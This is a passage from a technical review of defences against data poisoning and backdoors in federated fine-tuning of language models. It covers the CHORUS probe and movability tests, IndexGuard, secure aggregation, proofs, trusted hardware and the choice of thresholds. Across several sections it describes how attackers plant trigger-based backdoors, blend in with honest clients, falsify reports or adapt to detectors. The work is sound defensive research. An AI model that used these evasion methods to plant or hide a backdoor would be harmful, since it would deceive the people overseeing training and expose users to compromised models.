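Phrases such as "Here is the" are already likely under every adapter, so the receiver first discards strings with low movability in its own adapter. For the attacker's refusal in the main experiment, movability was about 1.07 in the receiver's adapter, so each token became almost three times as likely on average. It was −0.08 in the attacker's adapter, giving an attacker-to-receiver ratio of −0.07.

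Across the runs with one to three attackers, the ratios were at most 0.024 for attackers and at least 0.110 for honest senders. The threshold of 0.1 separates the two groups, but it is close to the lowest honest value and comes from the same experiments, so another federation would need to recheck it.

A low ratio also doesn't prove that the memorised string is malicious. A hospital might end every answer with the same advice to see a doctor. Its adapter would have memorised that sentence and a bank's wouldn't have, so the bank might reject the hospital. A client that contributes many refusals in one standard wording could fail both tests. The honest participants in each experiment all used Alpaca or all used Dolly, so the experiments barely test either case.

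### How well CHORUS works

An adapter that fails either test stays out of the average for that round. Each participant also keeps a record of its neighbours. After rejecting a neighbour's adapter twice in a row, the participant marks that neighbour as "suspected" and stops merging its adapters. If it rejects three more within five rounds, it ejects the neighbour; otherwise, the neighbour becomes trusted again. The participant tests an ejected neighbour only every ten rounds, and one clean result moves it back to suspected.

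The main experiments ran for 24 rounds with one attacker among the sixteen participants. The attacker poisoned 15% of its Alpaca data or 30% of its Dolly data. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that the attacker's neighbours refused after the final round, and the percentage of honest adapters rejected.

| Model and data | Refused, no defence | Refused, AlignIns | Refused, CHORUS | Honest rejected, AlignIns | Honest rejected, CHORUS |
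|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, Alpaca | 48.15 | 22.96 | 1.85 | 37.30 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2-7B, Dolly | 52.96 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 34.26 | 2.58 |
| Qwen 3-8B, Alpaca | 62.59 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 34.95 | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3-8B, Dolly | 60.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 35.65 | 4.66 |

CHORUS rejected every one of the attacker's adapters. Participants still refused a few triggered requests, but this was close to the normal rate, since participants who knew the attacker's identity and rejected only its adapters also refused up to 1.67% of them. AlignIns stopped the backdoor about as well in three of the four settings, and one of three runs caused its poor average in the fourth. CHORUS had a clearer advantage in rejecting far fewer honest adapters, although the way the researchers adapted AlignIns made many of its false alarms unavoidable.

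On Llama 2 with Alpaca, the probe alone caught 90.3% of the attacker's adapters and the movability test alone caught 91.8%. The two tests tended to miss different adapters, because the probe works from the first round but weakens later, while the movability test needs a few rounds to collect strings. Still, either test alone held attack success to about 2%, so one was enough to stop the backdoor in this setting.

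Ejection probably also contributed to the perfect detection rate. In the runs with reported timing, participants ejected the attacker in round 5 and would have tested it again only in round 15. Most later rejections must therefore have carried over from earlier tests. The probe-only run had no ejection, so the missing second test doesn't fully explain its lower rate.

CHORUS made each run take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, but added only 404 bytes of messages to each adapter of about 80 MB.

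### Attackers that try to blend in

The main attacker ignored its neighbours' adapters, which kept its backdoor strong but also made its own adapter unusual. Biswas and colleagues therefore tested a second attacker that merged other participants' adapters, as honest participants do. CHORUS still caught it every time, and the attacker's neighbours refused 2.22% of triggered requests. A classifier of adapter weights, trained with the correct labels, had identified the first attacker without false alarms but missed the second in all 22 cases. It had apparently learned to recognise an adapter that hadn't merged with others. This comparison is relevant to federations with a server, where even a malicious client normally starts each round from the shared adapter.

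Another attacker knew the test words and trained its adapter to answer normally when they appeared. The training took effect too late to prevent its ejection in round 5. But by the check in round 15, its three receivers measured refusal rates of 6.7%, 16.7% and 0%, so the probe alone would have readmitted it, though the movability test still rejected it.

Each of the two results comes from a single run. The experiments don't include an attacker that adapts to the movability test, for example by teaching many differently worded refusals so that no single string stands out.

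### Running the tests on a server

The probe would take a server less computation than a full test with harmful prompts. Testing three clients per round over 100 rounds would require 9,000 answers, plus 1,500 beam searches to recover strings. The server could write the prompts from public instructions and repeat the probe with several sets of them to protect against unlucky results, in place of the vote. False reports would no longer be a concern because the server would do all the testing.

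The movability test is harder to transfer because a server has no adapter of its own to compare with. It could use the shared adapter, but if that adapter has already learned the backdoor, the attacker's string will barely move in it and the filter for common phrases will discard the string. The base model avoids that problem, but it hasn't learned the harmless phrases that clients have, so it might cause more false alarms. An adapter that the server trains on a small trusted dataset might be a better reference. Nobody has tested these options.

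The server could also ask clients to do the testing. Older defences such as BaFFLe (2021) and CrowdGuard (2024) had clients help check for backdoors, but they were designed for classifiers. Sending one client's adapter to others would also expose it to more parties, which some federations wouldn't allow. A closer predecessor of CHORUS, *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026), has neighbours check each other's image models without a server. It recovers a trigger by gradually adjusting pixels, but text can't be adjusted gradually in the same way.

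### Backdoors that don't end in a refusal

CHORUS's probe counts refusals, so it would miss a backdoor that adds a link to an otherwise normal answer. A tester could demonstrate added links instead, but would need a separate probe for every kind of behaviour they considered plausible. The movability test is more general because it could, in principle, recover a fixed link as easily as a fixed refusal.

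A prompting test that searches for a consistent string in the adapter's outputs would struggle with a backdoor whose outputs share a meaning but not a wording. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to such detectors, because programmers can write the same security flaw in many ways. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests poses the same problem.

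A client that trains on unaligned pairs without any trigger could even look better than an honest one. Its adapter has learned to answer everything, so it would probably copy the demonstrated refusal less often. To detect both attacks, a server would need the direct test with harmful prompts as well as the probe.

### When neighbours aren't mostly honest

In a federation without a server, CHORUS assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest. If two of an honest participant's three neighbours were malicious, they could report high refusal rates and make the third neighbour reject that participant's adapter. They could also protect an accomplice by reporting low rates. Each receiver runs the movability test itself, so false votes don't affect that result directly, but the choice of strings depends on counts that other receivers report. Limiting how much any one receiver can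 add to those counts would make the choice harder to manipulate.

In the experiments with two and three attackers, the researchers placed the attackers so that no honest participant had more than one as a neighbour, which ensured that the assumption held. CHORUS caught every malicious adapter in those runs. If three attackers joined at random positions among sixteen participants, each honest participant would have about an 8% chance of having at least two malicious neighbours, so on average this would happen to about one of the thirteen honest participants. The attackers in the experiments also weren't neighbours of each other, so only honest participants voted on the malicious adapters.

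## Detecting poisoned clients when the server cannot see single updates

Krum, FedGraph and Safe-FedLLM need each client's update, and prompting tests need each client's adapter. Many federations keep both from the server because an update can reveal the text a client trained on. The server can still test the shared model and find that it has stopped refusing harmful requests, but the test won't identify the client responsible. To find that client, the server needs other evidence, such as a small part of each update or a proof about the update. It could also rely on a program that inspects the updates inside protected hardware.

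### What an update can reveal

Someone who holds a client's update can sometimes reconstruct the training examples it was computed from. *TIGER* (2026), a study of such reconstruction, reports that attacks have been very successful on images, but that recovering text from modern language models is still difficult. It warns that failed attempts may understate the risk, since a better attack could succeed on the same updates.

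Adapter gradients can reveal training text, even though adapters have far fewer parameters than full models. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recovered the text almost perfectly in tests on models up to Qwen2.5-7B and batches of up to 128 examples. The server followed the protocol and only analysed what it received. However, the texts were mostly single sentences, and the attack doesn't directly apply to LoRA, which has a different design from the adapters tested.

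*MineGrad* reconstructs data from LoRA gradients, mainly with small models, but its server tampers with the base model and the adapter before sending them out. Clients can block part of that attack by comparing the base model with a trusted copy.

Neither experiment shows that a server could recover long clinical notes from an ordinary LoRA upload, which combines many training steps. But a server can store an upload and try to recover the notes later, when attacks improve, so a hospital with a legal duty to protect its records has good reason to hide its updates now.

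### How secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without learning any individual update. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 10, 5 and −50 for one entry in the adapter. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 62, and B and C share 18.

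| Client | True update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +37, +62 | 109 |
| B | 5 | −37, +18 | −14 |
| C | −50 | −62, −18 | −130 |
| Sum | −35 | 0 | −35 |

Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value on its own gives no information about the true one. For a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples before adding the masks. If a client goes offline partway through, its masks no longer cancel, so clients also give each other pieces of the secrets needed to remove those masks.

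Hiding single updates from the server is practical for adapters. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) used encryption that allows updates to be added while encrypted, instead of masks. Combining three adapter-sized updates took 11.33 seconds, which was negligible compared with local training, and didn't reduce accuracy.

But a detector loses a lot of information. The server sees only the sum, −35. It would get the same sum from clients that sent −10, −10 and −15, so it can't tell that C's update strongly opposed the other two. Krum has no distances to compare, FedGraph has no similarities to build a graph from, and there is no single client's adapter to prompt. The masks would still have cancelled if C had sent −5,000, so they don't limit the size of an update. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation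 for Federated Learning* (2026) also notes that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but doesn't stop clients from submitting adversarial updates.

In principle, the parties could run a rule such as Krum on encrypted updates. But in *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) judged the general-purpose cryptography this requires too resource-intensive to be practical.

Secure aggregation hides less in a small federation. If two of three clients send the server their individual updates, the server can subtract them from the sum and recover the third client's update.

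### Sending positions instead of values

*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, ICML 2026) proposes a compromise in which each client reveals which adapter entries changed most, but not their values or the direction of the change. Like FedGraph, the method looks for clients that agree too much.

In the motivating experiment, ten clients trained together, and two of them were malicious, each poisoning 5% of its data with a fixed trigger sentence. If all the clients held equal amounts of data, only 1% of the examples were poisoned. The attack success rate still rose quickly and approached 100%, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed stable.

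One round of IndexGuard works as follows:

1. The server sends out the current adapter. All clients number its entries in the same way, using only the adapters on two kinds of attention matrix, the query and value projections.
2. Each client trains, finds the $K$ entries whose values changed most in either direction, and sends their positions. $S_i$ is the set of positions from client $i$.
3. The server computes the overlap between every two clients:

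$$\text{overlap}_{ij}=\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{K}.$$

4. It clusters the clients by overlap, normally into two groups. Each group's cohesion is the average overlap between its members.
5. It flags a group if its cohesion is at least 0.05 above the median for all groups and it has at most 0.7 times as many members as the largest group. It never flags the largest group.
6. The remaining clients send their full updates through secure aggregation.

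During a short warm-up, each client looks for a $K$ large enough to cover most of the total change in its adapter and to give similar positions when it repeats the calculation on different samples of its data. The server then sets $K$ to the median of the clients' choices, and it stays fixed for the rest of training.

Take $K=4$ and four clients, of which C and D are malicious.

| Client | Positions sent | Overlap with A | Overlap with B | Overlap with C | Overlap with D |
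|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 9, 14 | – | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 2, 7, 9, 20 | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 5, 11, 16, 18 | 0.25 | 0 | – | 0.75 |
| D | 2, 11, 16, 18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | – |

Clustering puts A with B and C with D. The malicious pair, C and D, has a cohesion of 0.75, above the median of 0.625, but the server still accepts all four clients because the two groups are the same size. If an honest client E joins and sends positions 2, 9, 12 and 21, it overlaps with A and B by 0.50 each, so clustering puts it in their group. The malicious group then has two members and the honest group has three. Two is below the limit of $0.7\times3=2.1$, so the server excludes the malicious group, and A, B and E go on to secure aggregation.

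Dogani and colleagues explain the high overlap by assuming that a shared trigger puts the same $K_T$ positions into every malicious client's list. If each malicious client's list includes all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected overlap between two malicious clients is at least

$$(1-2\delta)\frac{K_T}{K}.$$

In the example, positions 11, 16 and 18 come from the trigger, so with $\delta=0$ the minimum is 3/4. Honest clients with similar data can overlap just as much, so the formula doesn't guarantee detection.

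### How well IndexGuard separates clients

The main detection tests used 30 clients, six of them malicious, with 5% of each malicious client's data poisoned. IndexGuard made no mistakes on two instruction-following datasets in which a trigger produces toxic answers. The next table shows its accuracy (%) on AG News, the news-sorting dataset. The middle column is for the most uneven division of news topics, and the last is for a test with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

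| Trigger | 30 clients | Most uneven topics | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.2 |
| Rare word | 98.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
| Sentence structure | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Biblical style | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.6 |

Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is here, because four fifths of the clients are honest and a detector that accepted everyone would score 80%. Dogani and colleagues don't report recall and false positive rates separately, so it's unclear whether the few errors were missed attackers or excluded honest clients.

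The defence stopped the backdoor in tests on two tasks, but accuracy on normal inputs fell from 92.1% to 89.5% on one and from 69.0% to 65.1% on the other. The researchers attribute the drop to losing the malicious clients' data, most of which was clean. The extra computation was negligible, with finding and sending the positions adding about one second to an 817-second round for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

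One published example suggests that the margin can be very small. Nine of 30 clients used the biblical-style trigger, and the paper's pairwise overlaps average about 0.33 between attackers, 0.29 between honest clients and 0.24 for mixed pairs. Clustering might well separate the groups, but the published rule wouldn't flag the attackers. The median cohesion is about 0.31, so a group needs about 0.36 to be flagged, and the attackers have only 0.33. The high accuracy in the table presumably depends on some other cut-off, and a federation would have to find its own.

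IndexGuard also can't flag a lone attacker, because its rule looks for cohesion within a group and a single client has none. Every detection test with reported numbers had at least two malicious clients. The honest clients in each test also shared a task, so IndexGuard may have the same risk as FedGraph of mistaking similar organisations for colluding attackers.

Attackers can also avoid agreeing with one another by using different triggers, though this weakens the attack. With three malicious clients out of ten, one shared trigger reached 82.9% attack success by round 5. When each attacker used a different kind of trigger, average attack success was only 33.4% by round 10.

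For mixed triggers, Dogani and colleagues changed the rule to also flag groups with unusually low overlap with the largest group. With this change, accuracy was between 90.0% and 100%. But if neither check flags anyone, the new rule still excludes the group least similar to the majority. If there were no attackers, it would remove honest clients in every round, most likely those with the most unusual data.

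### False reports and what positions reveal

The basic protocol does not force clients to report their true positions. Dogani and colleagues tested attackers that trained on poisoned data but replaced some of the positions in their reports with ones from clean training. When 10% of the positions that differed between the two came from the poisoned version, detection was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55. (AUC is the chance that a random malicious client looks more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.50.) At 50%, detection was perfect.

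The researchers describe this as a trade-off for the attacker because, without a defence, the attack succeeded 55.1% of the time in the first case and 82.4% in the second. But a backdoor that works more than half the time is still a serious failure. It's also unclear why a false report should weaken the attack at all. The report and the update are separate messages, so a client could report entirely clean positions and then send a full-strength malicious update, and secure aggregation would hide the mismatch.

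A client could prove that its report matches a hidden update without revealing the update's values. The prototype took 4.02 seconds to produce such a proof and 0.86 seconds to check it, but the hidden update had only 32 numbers, while an adapter has millions. The proof would also have to cover the same update that the client later sends through secure aggregation. Otherwise, the client could prove its report against one update and submit another.

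The positions can also reveal something about the data, although the paper doesn't measure how much. If a server suspected that a client held a particular document, it might train on that document and check whether the same positions changed most.

To prevent this, clients can use a shared secret key to replace each position with a scrambled code that changes every round. Within a round, equal positions still produce equal codes, so the server can compute the same overlaps without knowing the positions. But every client needs the key, including any malicious ones. If one of them gives it to the server, the server can compute the code for every possible position and reverse the scrambling. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to future work. Even without the key, the server can tell from the overlaps which clients have similar updates, and perhaps similar data.

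Excluding clients can also weaken secure aggregation. If the server accepts A, B and C in one round and only A and B in the next, the difference between the two sums gives a rough estimate of C's update, as long as updates change slowly. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a server learned about clients' data from sums over changing groups. A dishonest server could even announce an accepted group of one client. Clients should therefore refuse to upload unless the group is large enough, and they need a way to check that its other members are real.

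### Proving that an update is within limits

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing the value. The client first sends a commitment, which hides the value from the server and prevents the client from changing it later.

The simplest useful condition is a limit on the size of the update, $\lVert u\rVert\le B$. RoFL combines this check with secure aggregation. In its experiments with image classifiers, a single malicious client that took part in one round could insert a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, enough to outweigh all the honest clients. A size limit prevented this, even when the client used any of three attacks designed to stay within the limit.

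But the limit on update size had little effect on backdoors for rare inputs, such as pictures of one airline's planes, which hardly appeared in the honest clients' data. Lycklama and colleagues explain that models need to memorise rare cases to work well, so they also learn an attacker's false ones. A trigger phrase such as "silver teapot" is also rare. Unaligned pairs don't need an oversized update either, because ordinary training on them produces one of normal size.

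Armadillo makes such proofs more practical for phones. A malicious client can affect the sum only by choosing values within the permitted limits, and can't stop the server from getting a result. Each aggregation takes three rounds of messages, compared with nine to thirteen for the best earlier system. In simulations with 1,000 clients, an aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds.

Those figures are for small models. A client needed about 1.1 seconds of computation for roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for roughly 16,000. At that rate, the 3.41 million numbers in Tao and colleagues' Llama adapters would take about 50 minutes per round on the same laptop-class processor. Ma and colleagues say that large language models are outside the system's scope and that more sophisticated attacks can evade size limits.

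### Proving that the training was correct

A much stronger proof covers the training itself. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets a client prove that it computed a LoRA training step correctly, without revealing the data or the model's parameters. The proof includes the forward pass, the gradient computation and the adapter update. A client couldn't invent an update, because the proof would fail.

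The researchers measured one training step on a single example, using an A100 data-centre GPU. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds and the commitments another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking took less than 4 seconds. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a client trained on 160 examples per round. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, the proof and commitments for one client's round would take about 12 to 36 hours.

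Even if such proofs became cheap, they would not show that the data are harmless. Zero-knowledge training proofs establish a relation of the form

$$\text{new adapter}=\text{Train}(\text{old adapter},\text{hidden data}).$$

This holds for the yeast pair, the teapot pair and the message that tricks a neighbour out of her password. A malicious client that trains normally on harmful pairs, like the one in Ye and colleagues' experiments, can produce a valid proof every time, and so can an honest hospital that doesn't know its data are poisoned. Dogani and colleagues make the same point about proofs for reported positions.

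A client could also prove that a safety classifier had accepted every example in the hidden data. That would stop a hostile operator from skipping the filter, which is the main weakness of screening inside clients. But the proof would not rule out poisoned examples that the classifier misses, and classifiers miss most backdoors and harmless-looking examples. Proving that the classifier ran on every example would also require more computation.

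Proofs can also check the server. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the party that combines the updates proves that it compared them correctly, excluded those that failed a similarity threshold and averaged the rest with the right weights. The proofs don't reveal which clients it excluded, or how many, so attackers get less feedback for adjusting their updates. The proofs guard against a server that cheats when it filters clients, but they don't improve the filter itself, and filters based on general similarity have mostly failed against harmful instruction data.

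### Running the detector in trusted hardware

A federation can run a computation inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into, instead of proving it mathematically. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes current hardware in which the processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never has. The protection also covers the GPU and its connection to the processor. Before sending anything, a client can request an attestation, a signed measurement of the software that the hardware loaded at launch.

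The server's operator could load Safe-FedLLM's classifier, FedGraph or a set of prompting tests into such an environment. Clients would check the attestation and then send their encrypted updates. The program would process each update individually, so detectors that need individual updates would work as before. It could release only the combined adapter and a list of suspected clients, so the operator would never see the individual updates.

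A client could also run its data filter and its training in one protected program. The server could then use the attestation and the program's signature on the finished update to verify that the filter had screened the training data. This would stop a hostile operator from screening one dataset and training on another, but the operator could still supply poisoned examples that the filter misses.

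*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) found that protected mode on H100 GPUs reduced the number of tokens generated per second by only 4–8%, and by less for larger batches and inputs. This is a fair guide to how much protected mode would slow prompting tests or a safety classifier, but the paper did not measure training.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that training large models inside trusted hardware is impractical because they don't fit on one machine. It proposes training at full speed on ordinary hardware while recording commitments to intermediate states. A protected processor can then recompute parts of the training and compare the results. Size is less of an obstacle for adapters. Tao and colleagues' clients needed about 21 GB of GPU memory to train an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model, which a single data-centre GPU can provide.

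For a few organisations with recent hardware, hardware attestation looks more practical than proving a whole training run. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips. An attestation identifies the program loaded at launch but doesn't show that its detector works well, so someone still has to review the program.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can affect the result. Federations usually achieve this in two steps. Each client, or a trusted program, shortens any update longer than a limit $C$, and someone then adds random noise to the sum:

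$$\bar u_k=u_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert u_k\rVert}\right),\qquad \text{result}=\sum_k \bar u_k+\text{noise}.$$

With $C=1$, for example, the update (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8).

If $R$ is the training result with all clients and $R'$ the result without one of them, the standard guarantee is that, for any set of outcomes $E$,

$$\Pr[R\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R'\in E]+\delta,$$

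and the same holds with $R$ and $R'$ exchanged. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. The guarantee was designed for privacy, but it also limits poisoning, because $E$ could be the set of models that contain a particular backdoor.

The limit weakens quickly as attackers join. Suppose $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=0$ and a bad outcome has a 1% chance with only honest clients. One malicious client could raise the chance to at most 2.7%, but three could raise it to as much as 20%, because the factor becomes $e^3$. If planted examples from a popular data source reach every client, the guarantee is useless. Attackers can also adapt, and *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) presents backdoor attacks on federations that use differential privacy.

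Noise also damages the model. Chen and colleagues found that differential privacy protected text from their reconstruction attack better than removing small gradient values did, but it reduced performance so much that they considered it unsuitable for real use. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* tested noise as a way to stop a finished model from repeating its training data. With Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise after LoRA training gave no better balance of privacy and performance than LoRA alone.

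If clients add noise before reporting anything, it affects detectors too. Dogani and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that noise of typical size $\sigma$ changes a client's list of top positions:

$$\Pr[\text{list changes}]\le 2M\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the number of adapter entries the method monitors, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the smallest change on the list and the largest change left off it. With two million entries, the bound falls below 1% only if the gap is at least about 12.6 times the noise. Neighbouring values among millions of numbers are almost always much closer than that. Detection can still work if the lists change somewhat, because it needs only partial overlap, but the bound gives little assurance that it will.

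### Revealing a little more

A federation can also let the server see more than the total but less than every update. *SAFELearning* (2021) divides clients into random groups and reveals part of the parameters, which keeps backdoors detectable under secure aggregation. In an average over 30 equally weighted clients, one malicious client contributes a thirtieth of the result. In a group of three, it contributes a third and is much easier to notice, but the server doesn't know which of the three is malicious.

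Assigning clients to new groups every round would help the server identify an attacker, because the attacker's group would look suspicious each time while its honest members changed. But each new grouping also gives the server another sum, and with enough sums it could start to work out individual updates, including those of honest clients.

Clients can also split each update between two or more servers, which check it together without any one server being able to read it alone. Ma and colleagues note that some of these systems run faster than single-server ones, but depend on the servers not sharing what they hold. That is hard to ensure when one company runs all the servers. It may be easier in a federation of hospitals, where two members that don't fully trust each other could each run a server.

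The table describes how each method performs when it works as designed. Every method except secure aggregation used by itself can limit or detect some attacks, but none directly checks that a client's data are harmless.

| Method | What the server learns about a client | What the method checks | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | Only its part in a sum | Nothing about the update | Enough other clients not to share their updates or secrets with the server |
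| Random groups | Its part in a small group's sum, and possibly some parameters | Whether a group's sum looks unusual | Most groups to be honest, and group members not to help the server |
| IndexGuard | Positions of its largest changes | Whether a minority of clients overlaps too much | Clients to report truthfully, and an honest majority |
| IndexGuard with scrambled positions | Its overlap with other clients | The same | Also every client to keep the shared key secret |
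| Proof of size | That the update is within the limit | The size of the update | The cryptography |
| Proof of training | That the update came from the stated training procedure | The calculation on the hidden data | The cryptography |
| Proof by the server that it filtered correctly | Possibly the whole update, depending on the design | The server's comparisons, exclusions and average | The cryptography, and the quality of the filter |
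| Detector in trusted hardware | Only the program's verdict | Whatever the loaded program tests | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever reviewed the program |
| Differential privacy | Depends on who clips the updates and adds the noise | Nothing, but it limits each client's influence | Whoever clips the updates and adds the noise |
| Several servers | Nothing that one server can read alone | Whatever the servers compute together | At least one server not to share its part |

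## Choosing thresholds, acting on a flag and repairing the shared model

A detector outputs a score or a flag, and people have to decide what to do about it. Published accuracy figures make this decision look easier than it is, because when attackers are rare, most of the clients that even a good detector flags are honest.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector flags 95% of malicious clients and 2.33% of honest ones, which is about what FedGraph averaged in its main test. If 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, it flags 9 or 10 of them and about 23 honest clients, so fewer than a third of the flagged clients are malicious. If 300 are malicious, about 95% of the flagged clients are malicious.

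| Malicious clients among 1,000 | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 23.1 | 29% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 22.1 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 21.0 | 82% |
| 300 | 285 | 16.3 | 95% |
| 500 | 475 | 11.7 | 98% |

With $p$ as the malicious share of clients, $R$ as recall and $F$ as the false positive rate, the last column is

$$q=\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)F}.$$

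For this detector, half the flags are wrong when 2.4% of clients are malicious.

Most published tests use 20% to 50% malicious clients, where false flags hardly matter. Tao and colleagues, for example, tested Safe-FedLLM in that range. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers assume such high shares because many attacks need them to work. They consider 1% to 10% more realistic, since breaking into many devices is expensive. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) had similarly criticized research on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy.

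The 1% to 10% range comes from federations of many devices. In a federation of ten hospitals, one compromised member is 10% of the clients, and poisoned examples from a shared source could reach all ten. An operator therefore needs separate estimates of how many clients might be hostile and how many might hold poisoned data.

Detection rates also change with the number of attackers. FedGraph did much worse against a lone attacker, and its results with one attacker among ten clients imply that only about a quarter of its exclusions removed the attacker.

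False flags also accumulate over a long training run. If ten honest hospitals upload in each of 100 rounds, a false positive rate of 2.33% produces about 23 false flags. If the errors were independent, each hospital would have about a 90% chance of at least one false flag, and a rule that expelled hospitals at their first flag would expel about nine of the ten on average.

### Matching the threshold to the response

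The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged client. Let $c_F$ be the cost of acting against an honest client and $c_M$ the cost of leaving a malicious one alone. Acting is worthwhile when $q\,c_M>(1-q)\,c_F$, which means

$$q>\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}.$$

Leaving one update out of one round does little harm. If merging a malicious update would be 20 times as harmful as losing an honest one, $q$ only has to exceed 1/21, or about 5%, to justify leaving out a flagged update. In the federation with 10 malicious clients among 1,000, $q$ is 29% after a single flag, which is well above that threshold. If wrongly expelling an honest client is as harmful as keeping a malicious one, $q$ has to exceed 50%, so expelling a client takes more than a single flag.

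A second flag can close that gap. Each flag multiplies the odds that a client is malicious by $R/F$, here about 41. Odds of 1 to 99 become 0.41 to 1 after one flag and almost 17 to 1 after two, a probability of 94%. But this assumes that the two flags would be wrong for unrelated reasons. If a detector flags a children's hospital because its records are unusual, it will probably do so every round, and the repeated flags add little to the first. A flag from a different kind of test, such as the adapter's answers to harmful prompts, is better evidence than another from the same detector.

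The false positive rate has to be measured on clients like those in the real federation. Ten honest hospitals are too few to estimate it precisely. If a detector flags none of them, its true false positive rate for such hospitals could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Extra rounds don't improve the estimate much if the flags depend mainly on each hospital's data.

Other published detectors make far more mistakes. In a synthetic test with 20% malicious clients, the system in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) accepted 18.7% of compromised updates and rejected 11.1% of honest ones. At those error rates, about 65% of its rejections would be correct in that test, but only 7% would be correct if 1% of clients were malicious.

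Changing how a detector calculates its score can greatly reduce false flags. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) scores each drone's model by how far its detection of faked GPS signals falls below the group's median. Some honest drones are always below the median, even without an attack. In development runs, an adjustment to the score cut the share of honest clients wrongly flagged from 20.5% to 0.3% without reducing the number of attackers caught.

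### Honest clients that look suspicious

Honest clients with unusual data are more likely to be falsely flagged. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a finding by Touat and colleagues that standard robust rules can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, especially data from minority groups. *RAB²-DEF* (2024) notes that defences that filter clients by performance often also remove clients with skewed data, whom it calls "poor clients".

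Hospitals differ in this way. Chen, Zhao and colleagues point out that people with different diseases choose different hospitals, and that large hospitals tend to have more data and fewer misdiagnoses. A small specialist clinic may therefore stand out for both its specialty and the quality of its records. If the federation excludes it, the shared model will be worst for the patients only that clinic treats.

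Testing a suspected client's model on trusted data can separate some unusual clients from malicious ones. In *FedReason* (2026), a language model sets each client's weight using statistics about the updates. One test had seven honest clients and three that trained on wrong labels. On a small trusted dataset, the malicious clients' models scored 5.6%, 7.6% and 13.4%, while the model of an honest client with skewed data scored 37.6%. The language model still excluded an honest client in two rounds before correcting the mistake. Krum, which keeps a single update, excluded six honest clients in every round.

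Another test in *FedReason* shows how attackers can make honest clients look malicious. Three malicious clients reversed the direction of their updates and made them large. One statistic compared each client with the average of the others. The large updates dominated every average, so the statistic flagged all seven honest clients. The language model used other evidence and excluded only the attackers.

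The accuracy test worked because wrong labels make a classifier less accurate. Unaligned pairs hardly affect a model's medical accuracy, so a server looking for them would also need to test the model with harmful prompts. That test could flag honest clients, because honest instruction data can also weaken refusals.

### What each response costs

Removing the suspicious examples is the mildest response, because an honest client keeps the rest of its data. But it works only if the filter finds almost all the poison. *SafeTune* (2026) filtered training data for models that write code describing computer chips. Filtering alone lowered the backdoor's success rate from 94% to 91% on one model and from 96% to 94% on another.

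A few poisoned examples left among many clean ones can still do harm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a poisoned set too small to create a backdoor alone can create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity about what triggers the behavior. If every bread question in the data mentions a silver teapot and gets an answer with a link, the model can't tell whether to add the link because of the teapot or the bread. Adding bread questions with no teapot and no link in the answer identifies the teapot as the trigger. A client that has filtered its data should therefore test the model it trains, not just count the examples it removed.

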